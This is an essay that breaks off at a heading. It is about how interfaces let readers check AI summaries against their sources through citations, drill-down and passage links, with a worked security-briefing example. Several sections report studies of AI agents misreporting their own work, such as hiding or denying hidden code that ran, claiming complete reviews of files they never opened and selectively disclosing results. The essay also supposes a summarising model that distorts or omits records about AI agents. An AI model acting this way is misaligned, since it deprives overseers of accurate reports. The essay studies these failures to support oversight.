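# How interfaces can keep readers of AI summaries in touch with the source material

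## What a reader loses when an AI summary replaces the source

An AI summary is a text, report or dashboard commentary that a language model writes from a larger body of material. Hospitals use AI summaries to condense patient charts, software developers to find out what a coding agent did while they were away, and managers to keep track of thousands of complaints, tickets or log entries that nobody has time to read. The raw records are the original items, before any AI summarised them. Many people who make decisions based on a summary never see the raw records. The Tribune's *AI-generated analysis may slow strategic decisions without human oversight* covers a report by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that executives were struggling to review the growing volume of AI-written analysis and to verify the assumptions behind it.

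Designers can give readers a way to get to the raw records from the page that shows the summary. Whether this protects a reader depends on the kind of error in the summary and on what the reader does next.

A summary leaves out most of its source. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much is lost with coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code for a developer. They compared the agents' closing reports with logs of what the agents had done in more than 5,000 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. But reports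 from sessions in which the developer later had to correct the agent's code were only 1.6 percentage points less complete than the rest, so readers can't use a report's incompleteness as a sign that the code needs correcting.

### Fabrication, distortion and omission

Suppose a company's incident log contains this entry: "Contractor laptop missing since Monday. Disk probably encrypted, IT checking. Two client files on it." A summary of this entry can go wrong in three ways.

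- Fabrication is a statement with no basis in the source: "Police recovered the laptop on Wednesday."
- Distortion is a statement that misreports something in the source: "The missing laptop has an encrypted disk."
- Omission is material in the source that the reader needed and the summary leaves out: "A contractor lost a laptop on Monday", with no word about the client files.

Researchers classify these errors differently. *Where did you get that?* (2025), on summaries for analysts, separates statements that get the action, people or circumstances wrong from statements whose content isn't in the source, which is close to the division between distortion and fabrication here. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts errors in summaries of financial texts into ten categories, including swapped names, wrong numbers, lost negations and invented causes. Another is the loss of a qualifier, as when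 "probably encrypted" becomes "encrypted". This belongs with distortion rather than omission, because leaving out the word makes the statement false to the source. Viewpoint distortion, as *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) calls it, belongs there too. It occurs when a summary of a conversation presents one speaker's claim as fact. In a security log, for example, "the supplier says no data left the network" would become "no data left the network".

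The line between fabrication and useful context is not always clear. A briefing that explains what a piece of malware does may include a sentence that helps the reader even though no record supports it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human writers more often add outside material deliberately, as context, while language models more often make it up.

Omission is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on what the reader needed. In *OmitEHR*, a study of hospital summaries, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) split it into two judgments: whether a sentence in the patient's record is important enough to belong in the summary, and whether the summary covers it. They also explain that omissions are harder to find than false statements, because someone can look for false statements by checking each sentence of the summary, but has to go through the source to find what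 was left out.

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking summaries against their sources. One of its views lays out the source documents as a map and places each summary sentence near the documents that support it. In the paper's example, the sentences gather around documents on global infrastructure, while a separate cluster on dark matter and scramjets has hardly any summary text near it. A summary could largely leave out a topic in this way even if every sentence in it were correct.

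The available counts suggest that omissions are now more common than hallucinations (statements the source does not support), at least in medicine and research. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. They also cite an evaluation with a smaller gap, in which 47% of emergency-department summaries by GPT-4, an older model, contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave long answers about research papers on microbes and cancer. Their answers contained no fabrications or distortions, but had 67 and 68 omissions respectively. The experts also left things out. GPT-5's answers contained 62 points, all faithful to the papers, that the experts' answers lacked, so some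 of the apparent omissions are probably disagreements about what belongs in an answer.

### Honest error and deliberate selection

Most omissions can happen without anything in the system favouring them. Li (2026) argues in *Discovery-Oriented Faceting* that summarising tools favour the main themes of a collection and hide edge cases and minority views. *Gavel* (2026) shows the effect in legal work. The five best models it tested did well on items such as filing dates and judges' names, and worst on rare items such as settlements. Settlement terms appeared in only 8 of the 100 cases, and rare items usually sat near the end of the documents.

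Deliberate selection differs in that the system has identified an item as relevant and leaves it out because of what a reader would do on learning of it. The closest evidence comes from agents that report on their own work, since researchers can compare the report with the log. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked in folders where one file had the same name as a legitimate code module, so loading the module could run hidden code. The hidden code ran in 62 trials. In 46 of them the agent's text showed awareness of the risk, yet only 13 final reports mentioned it, and 3 of those denied that the code had run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case in which research agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and disclosed the selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts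 showed that they were aware of it. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found that when agents had knowingly acted without authorisation, between 5% and 71% of their reports were false, depending on the model.

Even when an agent has noticed a risk, leaving it out of the report doesn't show intent to hide it, since the agent may have dropped it along with many other details. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt publicly reported agent accidents and ran current models through them. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Many of these reports may have left out damage that the agent had not recognised. In 164 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's text never named the hazard before the harmful step.

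In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and checked which ones they opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs the report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The study does not address intent, but a person relying on the report is equally badly off whatever the cause. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

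The choice of safeguard depends on whether a model makes honest errors or leaves material out deliberately. Honest errors cluster where material is rare, long or ambiguous, and someone who measures them on ordinary summaries can expect roughly the same rate next month. Deliberate omissions would affect exactly the items the reader most needs, so a good average score would provide little reassurance. A model could summarize 99.7% of 4,000 records faithfully and still omit the 12 that matter most to the reader.

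This is most worrying when the summary is about AI systems. The model writing it may be the same model as the agent in the records, or a closely related one from the same company, and the records may be grounds for restricting, retraining or withdrawing that model. Wang and colleagues, who used AI agents to build and check their own experiments, barred agents from checking their own work and had a model from another vendor review each build. These studies show agents giving incomplete accounts of themselves. None caught a model filtering a briefing about other AI systems, so that risk is an inference, but it is close enough to the evidence that a safeguard should work in both cases.

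### Twelve records in four thousand

In this invented example, a language model writes an executive a one-page security briefing every Monday from the week's 4,000 incident records. Most of the records are about phishing emails, failed logins or missing equipment. Twelve are about an AI agent entering systems without permission. Security staff flagged 120 records as needing attention, including all twelve about the AI agent.

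The twelve records are 0.3% of those that came in, but 10% of those the staff flagged. A 400-word page has one word for every ten records, so a strictly proportional briefing would give the twelve about one word.

Version A of the briefing contains this sentence: "Twelve records describe AI agents that opened additional systems during approved maintenance." Its citation points to the twelve records, but according to those records, nobody had approved anything. The sentence gets the number of records and the kind of agent right, but it distorts the one point that would make the executive call someone.

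Version B covers phishing, logins and equipment. Its sentences are accurate and its citations lead where they should. It never mentions the twelve.

The executive can't tell from either page whether the fault is an honest mistake. In version A, the model may have misread a form with "maintenance" in its title, or it may have picked the harmless reading because it was harmless, and the wording would be the same either way.

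### Four conditions for catching the error

A route from the summary to the source protects the executive only if four things happen:

1. The route leads to the right material.
2. The reader takes it.
3. The reader notices the problem.
4. The reader acts on it.

Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the chance of catching an error is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(catch) = P(leads) × P(takes | leads) × P(notices | leads, takes) × P(acts | leads, takes, notices)

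The upright bar means "given that". Because each probability takes the earlier steps as given, the formula does not require the steps to be independent. For version A, suppose the citation leads to the right records with probability 0.8, and the executive opens it with probability 0.12, notices the missing approval with probability 0.7 and acts on it with probability 0.9. These values are illustrative, not measured. The product is 0.8 × 0.12 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.060, or about 6%, so the false sentence stands about 94% of the time.

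Three of the four steps work well in this example, but the arrangement still almost always fails. The table shows the result of improving one step while the other three stay the same.

| Condition | Starting value | Chance of a catch if the value rises by 0.10 | Chance of a catch if the value reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route leads to the right material | 0.80 | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Reader takes it | 0.12 | 11.1% | 50.4% |
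| Reader notices the problem | 0.70 | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Reader acts | 0.90 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The chance of a catch is the product of the four steps' probabilities, so it grows by the same proportion as whichever one is improved. Adding ten percentage points nearly doubles a probability of 0.12 but raises one of 0.8 by only an eighth. If the designers perfected the other three steps but the executive looked no more often, the chance of a catch would still be only 12%. Getting the executive to look more often would therefore help most. For a reader who already opened nine citations in ten, noticing would be the weakest step, and the designers would do better to work on that.

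Raising one factor can also lower another. Someone under pressure to open more links may read each one less carefully. If the chance of looking rose to 0.5 but the chance of noticing fell by half to 0.35, the product would be 12.6%. That is about twice the starting figure, but about half the 25% it would have reached if the chance of noticing had not changed.

Whether readers notice an error depends partly on what they find when they follow a link. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. People who saw passages retrieved from the article judged about as well as people who had the full text. People who saw an AI-written explanation instead were less likely to detect the errors, an example of overreliance (accepting an AI output when it is wrong). A link that opens more AI-written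 text may therefore meet the first two conditions but make the third harder to meet.

Each citation is attached to a sentence, and version B has no sentence about the twelve records, so no citation leads to them. The first factor in the calculation is therefore zero, and so is the product, whatever the other values. An executive who opened every link would find each statement supported and might well trust the briefing more afterwards. Getting readers to look at the sources, the most effective measure against version A, does not help with version B unless they have somewhere to look besides the cited passages.

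Five methods can help readers get back to the source. Sentence-level citations link each statement in the summary to the passage said to support it. Access to the raw records lets readers drill down, level by level, from a summary or total to the items behind it. Side-by-side summaries present accounts of the same material by different models, so a topic missing from one may appear in another. An omission statement, included with the summary, lists what the summary excludes and why. With unfiltered samples, readers regularly look through raw records chosen by a rule that neither the summarising AI nor the staff reported on can influence.

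## What sentence-level citations promise and how they are made

A citation in a chatbot's answer is usually a small link after the sentence, while some medical tools highlight a line of the patient's notes instead. A footnote in a book or an article normally means that the author read the source and took the statement from it, but a citation in an AI summary can mean much less.

### What the link means

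Suppose the Monday briefing states that a contractor lost a laptop, and the sentence links to one of the week's incident records. The link can mean three different things:

- The system retrieved the record while it was preparing the briefing.
- The record supports the sentence.
- The sentence came from the record.

A system can retrieve a record and then misreport it. It can also write a sentence from what the model learned in training and attach a record that happens to agree. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, call a source corroborative if it supports a claim and contributive if it helped produce the claim. They note that, according to Google, the sources Gemini cited were not necessarily the ones it had used to write its answer.

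A source may also shape an answer without being cited. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected about 171,000 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 prompts directly to the companies' models. They split the answers into single claims and compared each claim with the web pages behind the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. Many of those claims probably came from the uncited pages, although the model could have produced some of them without the search.

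To check whether the laptop is missing, a reader needs only a record that supports the claim, whether or not the model used that record. Other questions depend on the claim's origin. If the briefing calls an incident "minor", the executive may want to know whether the security staff or the model chose that word, and a link to a record of a fairly small incident doesn't show who did.

All three meanings require the source to exist. Language models that write references from memory often invent them. In an early study described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Not all newer models do better. Experiments from 2023 to 2025 found rates from 19.9% to 91.4%, according to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in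 Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models with rates from 14% to 95%. Some invented references get past authors and reviewers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that a check of 300 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them.

Systems that search before they answer invent far fewer sources. Amani and colleagues found that only 1–2% of the web addresses in their data were invented. For the security briefing, the problem nearly disappears, because a simple program can check every cited record number against the list of 4,000 and reject any that isn't on it. However, the program can't tell whether a record supports the sentence that cites it.

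### Citation recall and precision

Researchers measure citation support in two ways. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The example below is a four-sentence summary of a few incident records, with four citations in total.

| Sentence | Cited record | Content of the record | Do the citations fully support the sentence? |
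|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails reached 31 people in finance. | Mail report | The same figure | Yes |
| A contractor's laptop is missing, and its disk is encrypted. | Laptop record | Laptop missing, disk "probably encrypted" | No |
| Failed logins rose after Tuesday's password change. | Login log; badge-reader fault | The log shows the rise; the fault is unrelated | Yes |
| Two server rooms stood unlocked overnight. | None | None | No |

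Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Precision depends on how we count the laptop record, which supports half of its sentence. Worledge and colleagues count a citation as precise if it supports at least one claim in the sentence. The mail report, the laptop record and the login log all meet that standard, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. Link accuracy is precision under a stricter rule, which requires the cited passage to support the whole sentence, and it is 2/4, or 50%.

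Automated evaluations often use a loose rule. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, instructs an AI judge to accept a citation if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. The laptop citation would pass, although "probably" is the word a worried client would care about. The paper's recall test is stricter about missing citations. A factual sentence without a citation scores zero, while introductions and transitions don't count.

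These measures date back to the first search engines that wrote answers instead of listing pages. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used paid raters to judge Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%, with precision ranging from 63.6% to 89.5% across the four engines. Liu told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that it was unclear how often the engines relied on retrieved material and how often they produced content from the model alone.

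The share of citations that support their claims (precision) can be much higher than the share of claims that are supported by a citation (recall). A system that makes fifty claims and cites only five of them, all correctly, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. Amani and colleagues started from the claims instead, and found that the citation right after a claim supported it for only 30–46% of claims. Many of the claims had no citation nearby or were supported by a citation elsewhere in the answer. At least 15–20% had no support in any page that the system had cited or found.

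What a precision score measures depends on what the evaluators check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on whether their links opened, whether the linked pages were on topic and whether the pages supported the facts in the cited statements. The models did worst, and differed most, on the last test. When research agents searched more widely, their scores on that test fell, while their scores for working links and relevant pages stayed about the same. A reader who confirms that a link opens a relevant page, without checking the facts, has therefore checked only what the systems already do fairly well.

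### How a system produces citations

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text with evidence attached. In most of the systems those papers describe, the model has the sources before it starts writing, because the system retrieves them or the user supplies them, and it writes the citations along with the text. The weekly briefing would probably work this way, with the 4,000 records as the supplied documents. The model produces a record number the same way it produces the other words in the sentence, so it can get the number wrong too.

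In about 18% of the approaches that use external sources, the model writes first and the system looks for evidence afterwards. Such a citation can show that a source supports a sentence, but it reveals little about where the sentence came from. It may also make the summary look better supported than it is, because a search for the record that best matches a sentence will tend to find one that agrees with it and may miss another that contradicts it.

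The remaining option is to start from quotations. Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 compose answers mainly from word-for-word quotes from retrieved passages, and a program then matched each quote to its place in the source. They also had GPT-4 rewrite those answers more freely while keeping track of which quotes each sentence was based on. Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% even in the freest versions. Because the quotes came first, the citations showed where the content came from as well as what supported it.

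Worledge and colleagues compared this with two systems that added citations after writing the answer. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google tool then looked for sources, and only 43.4% of the sentences had full support. The other was the public version of Gemini in August and September 2024, with 15.0%. Part of that gap arises because a model that answers without seeing any sources will write some sentences that no available source supports, so even perfect matching would find no citation for them.

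### The Traceable Text pipeline

For a summary of a document that the system already has, matching afterwards can work reasonably well. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, built a tool that links phrases in a summary of a patient's medical notes to passages in the notes. It uses three prompts to GPT-4, one after the other:

1. **Summarise.** The first prompt asks for a short summary that covers what a non-expert would find important and avoids jargon.
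2. **Split into claims.** The second asks the model to divide the summary into claims, as small as possible. The prompt includes examples in which the claims cover almost all of the text, so that few phrases end up without a link.
3. **Map claims to passages.** The third asks the model to find the passage in the notes that corresponds to each claim.

The page then shows the summary and the notes side by side. When the reader moves the pointer over a phrase in the summary, the matching passage lights up.

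Specialists in clinical informatics checked 159 links from ten notes and judged 129 (81%) completely correct. Another 18 (11%) had what the paper calls semantic issues, meaning that the summary differed slightly from the source. For example, one claim read "sore throat and cough" and linked to "rhinopharyngitis", an illness that often but not always involves both. The remaining 12 (8%) were incorrect. Counting the links with semantic issues as correct raises accuracy from 81% to 92%.

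Most of the incorrect links came from errors in the summary. If the first prompt produces a claim with no basis in the notes, there is no correct passage for the third prompt to link to, so the claim is either left without a link or linked to the closest passage available. In the paper's example, a summary stated that the doctor had requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but the link led to a line describing the condition as stable, with treatment to continue. The link counts as an error, but it takes the reader to the evidence against the claim, and Kambhamettu and colleagues went on to test whether readers noticed. Other incorrect links led to only part of the relevant material, such as one of two sentences. Kambhamettu and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that a reader who sees a link may assume that an unsupported claim has a source.

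They also say that the links are synthetic. The third prompt finds a passage that fits the claim, which may not be the passage that led GPT-4 to write it.

The check covered ten notes of about 300 words each, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Finding the right passage among 4,000 records is harder, though current models are also better. At the same error rate, about four links in a 20-link briefing would have something wrong. People could correct the links in advance, but this would be slow. The specialists needed 10 to 25 minutes to validate one summary of about 150 words against its note. At that pace, a 400-word briefing would take between half an hour and just over an hour, plus the extra time needed to check a source thousands of times longer.

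### How much of the source to point to

A sentence-level citation is attached to one sentence of the summary, but it can point to anything from a whole document to a few words. Of the studies surveyed by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs, 12% cited single sentences and 2% cited anything smaller. If a citation links to a 30-page investigation report, the executive may have to read for half an hour to confirm one statement, even if the citation is accurate.

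A cited sentence can include details the reader doesn't need and still lack context they do need. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the date also discusses pollution and coral bleaching, which are irrelevant to the question. It refers only to "the reef", so a reader who sees it alone can't tell which reef it means. Chen and colleagues would highlight the phrase with the date and the clause, two sentences earlier, that names the reef.

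Citations this short can more easily leave out something important. In the laptop record, highlighting only the word "encrypted" would seem to confirm that the disk is encrypted. Chen and colleagues require a citation to be sufficient as well as concise, which for security records should mean highlighting words like "probably" and "IT checking" too.

Quotation makes checking faster. Worledge and colleagues had 31 paid raters time themselves as they judged whether citations supported the sentences in answers to 480 questions. Checking took over 40% longer when the quotes were reworded, and the most freely worded answers took up to three times as long as the quoted ones. Readers only have to check that a quotation isn't out of context, but with a paraphrase they also have to decide whether it means the same as the original.

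However, raters found quoted answers less useful. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer strung together four sentences about the films and their directors and left the reader to work it out, while a freer version began with "No". The same problem is larger in a briefing that summarizes thousands of items, because it has to include many statements that don't appear in any single item. For example, no single incident record contains the statement that twelve records describe AI agents, because that is a count across records. A quotation can illustrate such a statement but can't prove it. A sensible compromise would be to paraphrase routine material and quote the records wherever a word like "approved" determines whether the reader needs to act.

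### Claim smoothing

Checking citations one at a time will miss a kind of error in statements that combine many sources, which Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which supports at least part of it, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows. One report in their study recommended three techniques for making AI models faster and stated that together they would prevent response times from growing. The cited papers showed that each technique could help in particular settings, but none had tested the three together.

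To measure this, Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from each report and collected the full text of the documents it cited. One AI agent searched those documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. The system grouped the findings by topic, and GPT-5 then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the conclusion can stand as written, 3 means it lacks an important qualification, 4 means it needs substantial narrowing, and 5 means it is fundamentally misleading.

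They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table shows the results for the largest set, 65 questions about AI research, together with the share of cited pages that each system opened.

| System | Cited pages opened | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% | 51.5% | 3.6% |
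| QUEST | 73.8% | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not observable | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Scores of 5 were rare, so most of these conclusions had some basis in the sources. The exact percentages deserve some caution. A person who scored 73 of the conclusions without knowing which system had written them agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's scores of 3 or more, and two human raters gave identical scores only 58% of the time. GPT-5 also comes from the same company as the two systems with the best results. But two judges from other companies, which gave higher scores overall, ranked Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini in the same order, as did the human rater. That check did not include the Claude models, so it doesn't test the gap between them and the GPT models.

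A model may have read part of a page without opening it, because a search tool can return text from the page along with its address. Singha Roy and colleagues could see what the search tool returned to Luna, which worked almost entirely from truncated excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, roughly a short paragraph. In 45 of 65 reports, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. It therefore usually saw only a small piece of a page, and the qualifications in a research paper tend to be further down. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 pages it cited, but that 2.3% counts only full pages it fetched separately. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the Claude models read of the pages they didn't open, because the company's search tool returns page content in encrypted form.

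Opening more pages doesn't guarantee a better report either. QUEST opened nearly three quarters of its sources, but a smaller model read each page and passed QUEST extracts chosen to suit what it was looking for. Opus 5.5 opened almost none of its sources, yet smoothed slightly less than QUEST.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence on whether reading helps. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and had them rewrite the reports. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. When the researchers also told the models to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources and avoid conclusive language that the documents didn't justify, the shares fell to 12% and 25%. The instructions without the documents had much less effect, so the models seem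 to have needed both the text containing the qualifications and instructions to keep them. For the weekly briefing, this suggests that giving the model all 4,000 records in full would not be enough alone.

### Citations in versions A and B

Suppose each version of the briefing has 20 sentences with one citation each. In version A, 19 sentences are accurate. The other places the twelve AI-agent incidents "during approved maintenance", which the records contradict. Recall is 19/20, or 95%. Precision is 100% under the loose rule, because the twelve records support the number of incidents and the kind of agent. Only the strict rule marks the citation as faulty.

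Building the briefing from quotations would probably have exposed this error earlier. The model could have quoted the word "maintenance" from the title of a form, but none of the incident records contains an approval, so a program that matches quotes to sources would have found no match for an invented one.

Version A can still mislead even if every sentence is true. The model could have written: "Twelve records describe AI agents that opened additional systems. IT carried out approved maintenance on Tuesday and Wednesday." Suppose the maintenance took place on other systems and both sentences have accurate citations. Recall and precision are both 100%, whichever rule applies. Most readers would still infer from the two sentences together that the agents had permission. Checking each link would correct that impression only if the reader noticed that the records cited for the first sentence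 never mention the maintenance.

Version B, which never mentions the twelve records, also scores 100% on every measure. It therefore beats the original version A, although version A at least links the executive to the right records. An organisation that chose its summarising model by citation scores alone would choose the one that left out the incidents.

Some of these tools can also show which parts of the source a summary uses. Traceable Text lets a reader hold down a key to highlight every passage in the notes that the summary draws on. The reader can go through the unhighlighted part of a 300-word note in about a minute. In the briefing, though, most of the 4,000 records would be unhighlighted, and the reader would need something other than the citations to get a useful account of them.

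The method for measuring smoothing has a similar limit, because it uses evidence only from documents the report cites. If version B concluded that "access controls held up well this week" and cited thirty records of blocked logins, the agent looking for contrary evidence would search those thirty and find none. The agent could find the twelve only if the security team gave it all 4,000 records.

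## Whether following a citation helps readers catch errors

Even if the citation behind the false sentence in version A of the briefing opens the right twelve records, the executive still has to notice that none of them contains an approval for the "approved maintenance". Researchers have tested readers in roughly this situation, using medical notes, science articles, factual claims and arithmetic problems. The results depend heavily on what readers find when they check.

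### Phrase links in medical notes

The most encouraging result comes from Kambhamettu and colleagues, who tested their linked summaries of medical notes on 21 people, most of them from a university's patient and family advisory council. One person didn't finish, so the analysis covered 20. In the part of the study on errors, each person answered four questions about four notes and their summaries. Every summary contained a real GPT-4 error, either a statement that contradicted the note or one that went beyond it. Readers had phrase links for two of the questions and no links for the other two.

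People answered 70% of the questions correctly with links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without them (5 of 40). They also took less time with links, 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. The notes were short enough to read in full, so the links probably helped by taking readers straight to the relevant line.

People's confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between answering with links and without them, even though seven in eight answers were wrong without links. An executive therefore can't rely on feeling that they understood the briefing to decide which sentences need checking.

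The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary reading. Kambhamettu and colleagues deliberately made the questions tricky. To answer correctly, a reader had to notice that the summary disagreed with the note, then tick every right option out of five and no wrong one. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. Anyone who believed the summary was likely to fail, which explains much of the 12.5%. The questions also pointed readers towards the faulty passage, a hint that an executive reading a 20-sentence briefing doesn't get. And there were only four faulty summaries, each accounting for a quarter of the answers, so a single unusually clear link could have changed the result substantially.

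The same people answered four more questions about summaries that doctors had checked. They got 90% right with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Most summaries in daily use probably resemble these checked summaries. When medical residents reviewed 34 of GPT-4's summaries, they reported fabrications in three and unsupported extrapolations in three.

### Source passages and AI explanations

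Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's science agency, ran a larger experiment with 162 people in three groups of 54. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. One group could open the full article. Another could open the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third could open an explanation written by a language model, but not the article.

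The model's real answers were all correct, so Irons and colleagues had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers people saw. For example, one wrong answer placed a study done in Scotland in Alberta, Canada.

| Support | Time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) | Right answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
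| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 98% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Out of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, people with an AI explanation accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly. These figures imply that they accepted about 69 of the 70 right answers and about 18 of the 30 wrong ones, so they caught about 12 errors.

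Irons and colleagues found that people with the AI explanation were significantly less accurate at judging the wrong answers than either of the other groups, though they were much faster than people with the article. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but that measure can hide missed errors, because a person who accepted every answer without looking would have scored 70%.

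The explanations hid errors partly because of how the researchers produced them. Their prompt gave the model an answer and asked it to justify why the answer was appropriate. Some explanations still included objections to a wrong answer, which the researchers left in, but often they supported the error. The researchers told participants that the explanation came from "a different AI" that would check the answer, but the same model had written both. The experiment therefore tested explanations that were written to support the answer but presented as an independent check. Explanations from a model instructed to look for faults might have done less harm.

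Irons and colleagues also connect the result to older research on automation, which found that people tend to work better when a machine finds information for them and to become less attentive when it recommends a decision. The three passages left the decision to the reader.

The experiment by Irons and colleagues measures one of the four conditions for catching an error, noticing it, among people who looked at the support. It can't show how often people look, because the researchers excluded an article from a participant's data if the participant hadn't opened the support or, with passages and explanations, had opened it for fewer than four of the five answers. They also replaced participants who had two or more articles excluded.

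### Earlier and later tests of AI explanations

The pattern first appeared with much weaker models. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 online workers judge claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Without help, participants judged 59% correctly. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73%, and an explanation by ChatGPT raised it to 74% in less than half the time. When the explanation was wrong, however, accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% on the same claims for people without help and 54% for people with the passages. Some participants wrote that the explanations convinced them because they quoted the passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

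Si and colleagues tried two remedies. The first showed an argument for the claim next to an argument against it. The second showed the explanation and the passages together, with citations linking them, which is close to what a reader of a cited AI summary sees. Both reduced overreliance, but neither produced better judgments than showing the passages alone.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the parts of an AI fact-checker's output separately. The fact-checker they built searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups, averaging about 72 people, saw different parts of this output while judging sentences written by Gemini. The analysis focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence and its verdicts were right only about 60%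 of the time.

People who did their own research without the fact-checker judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Only one version of the fact-checker improved on this significantly. It showed the search results and quotes without any reasoning or verdict, and people who used it judged 73.3% correctly. The table splits that result by whether the verdict hidden from these participants was right.

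| | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The difference in the right-hand column could be chance, but the quotes did no measurable harm. When people also saw the reasoning and the verdict, they judged 86% correctly where the fact-checker was right. Where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

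Another experiment, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), gave people only the model's opinion, in the form of its two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The model's opinion seems to help mainly when it is correct, but people checking a summary most need help when the model is wrong.

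In the briefing, a citation should therefore open the incident record itself, not a generated paragraph about it. If the security team also wants an AI comment on each sentence, the page could hide it until the executive has made a judgment. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it.

### Highlights that make wrong answers look right

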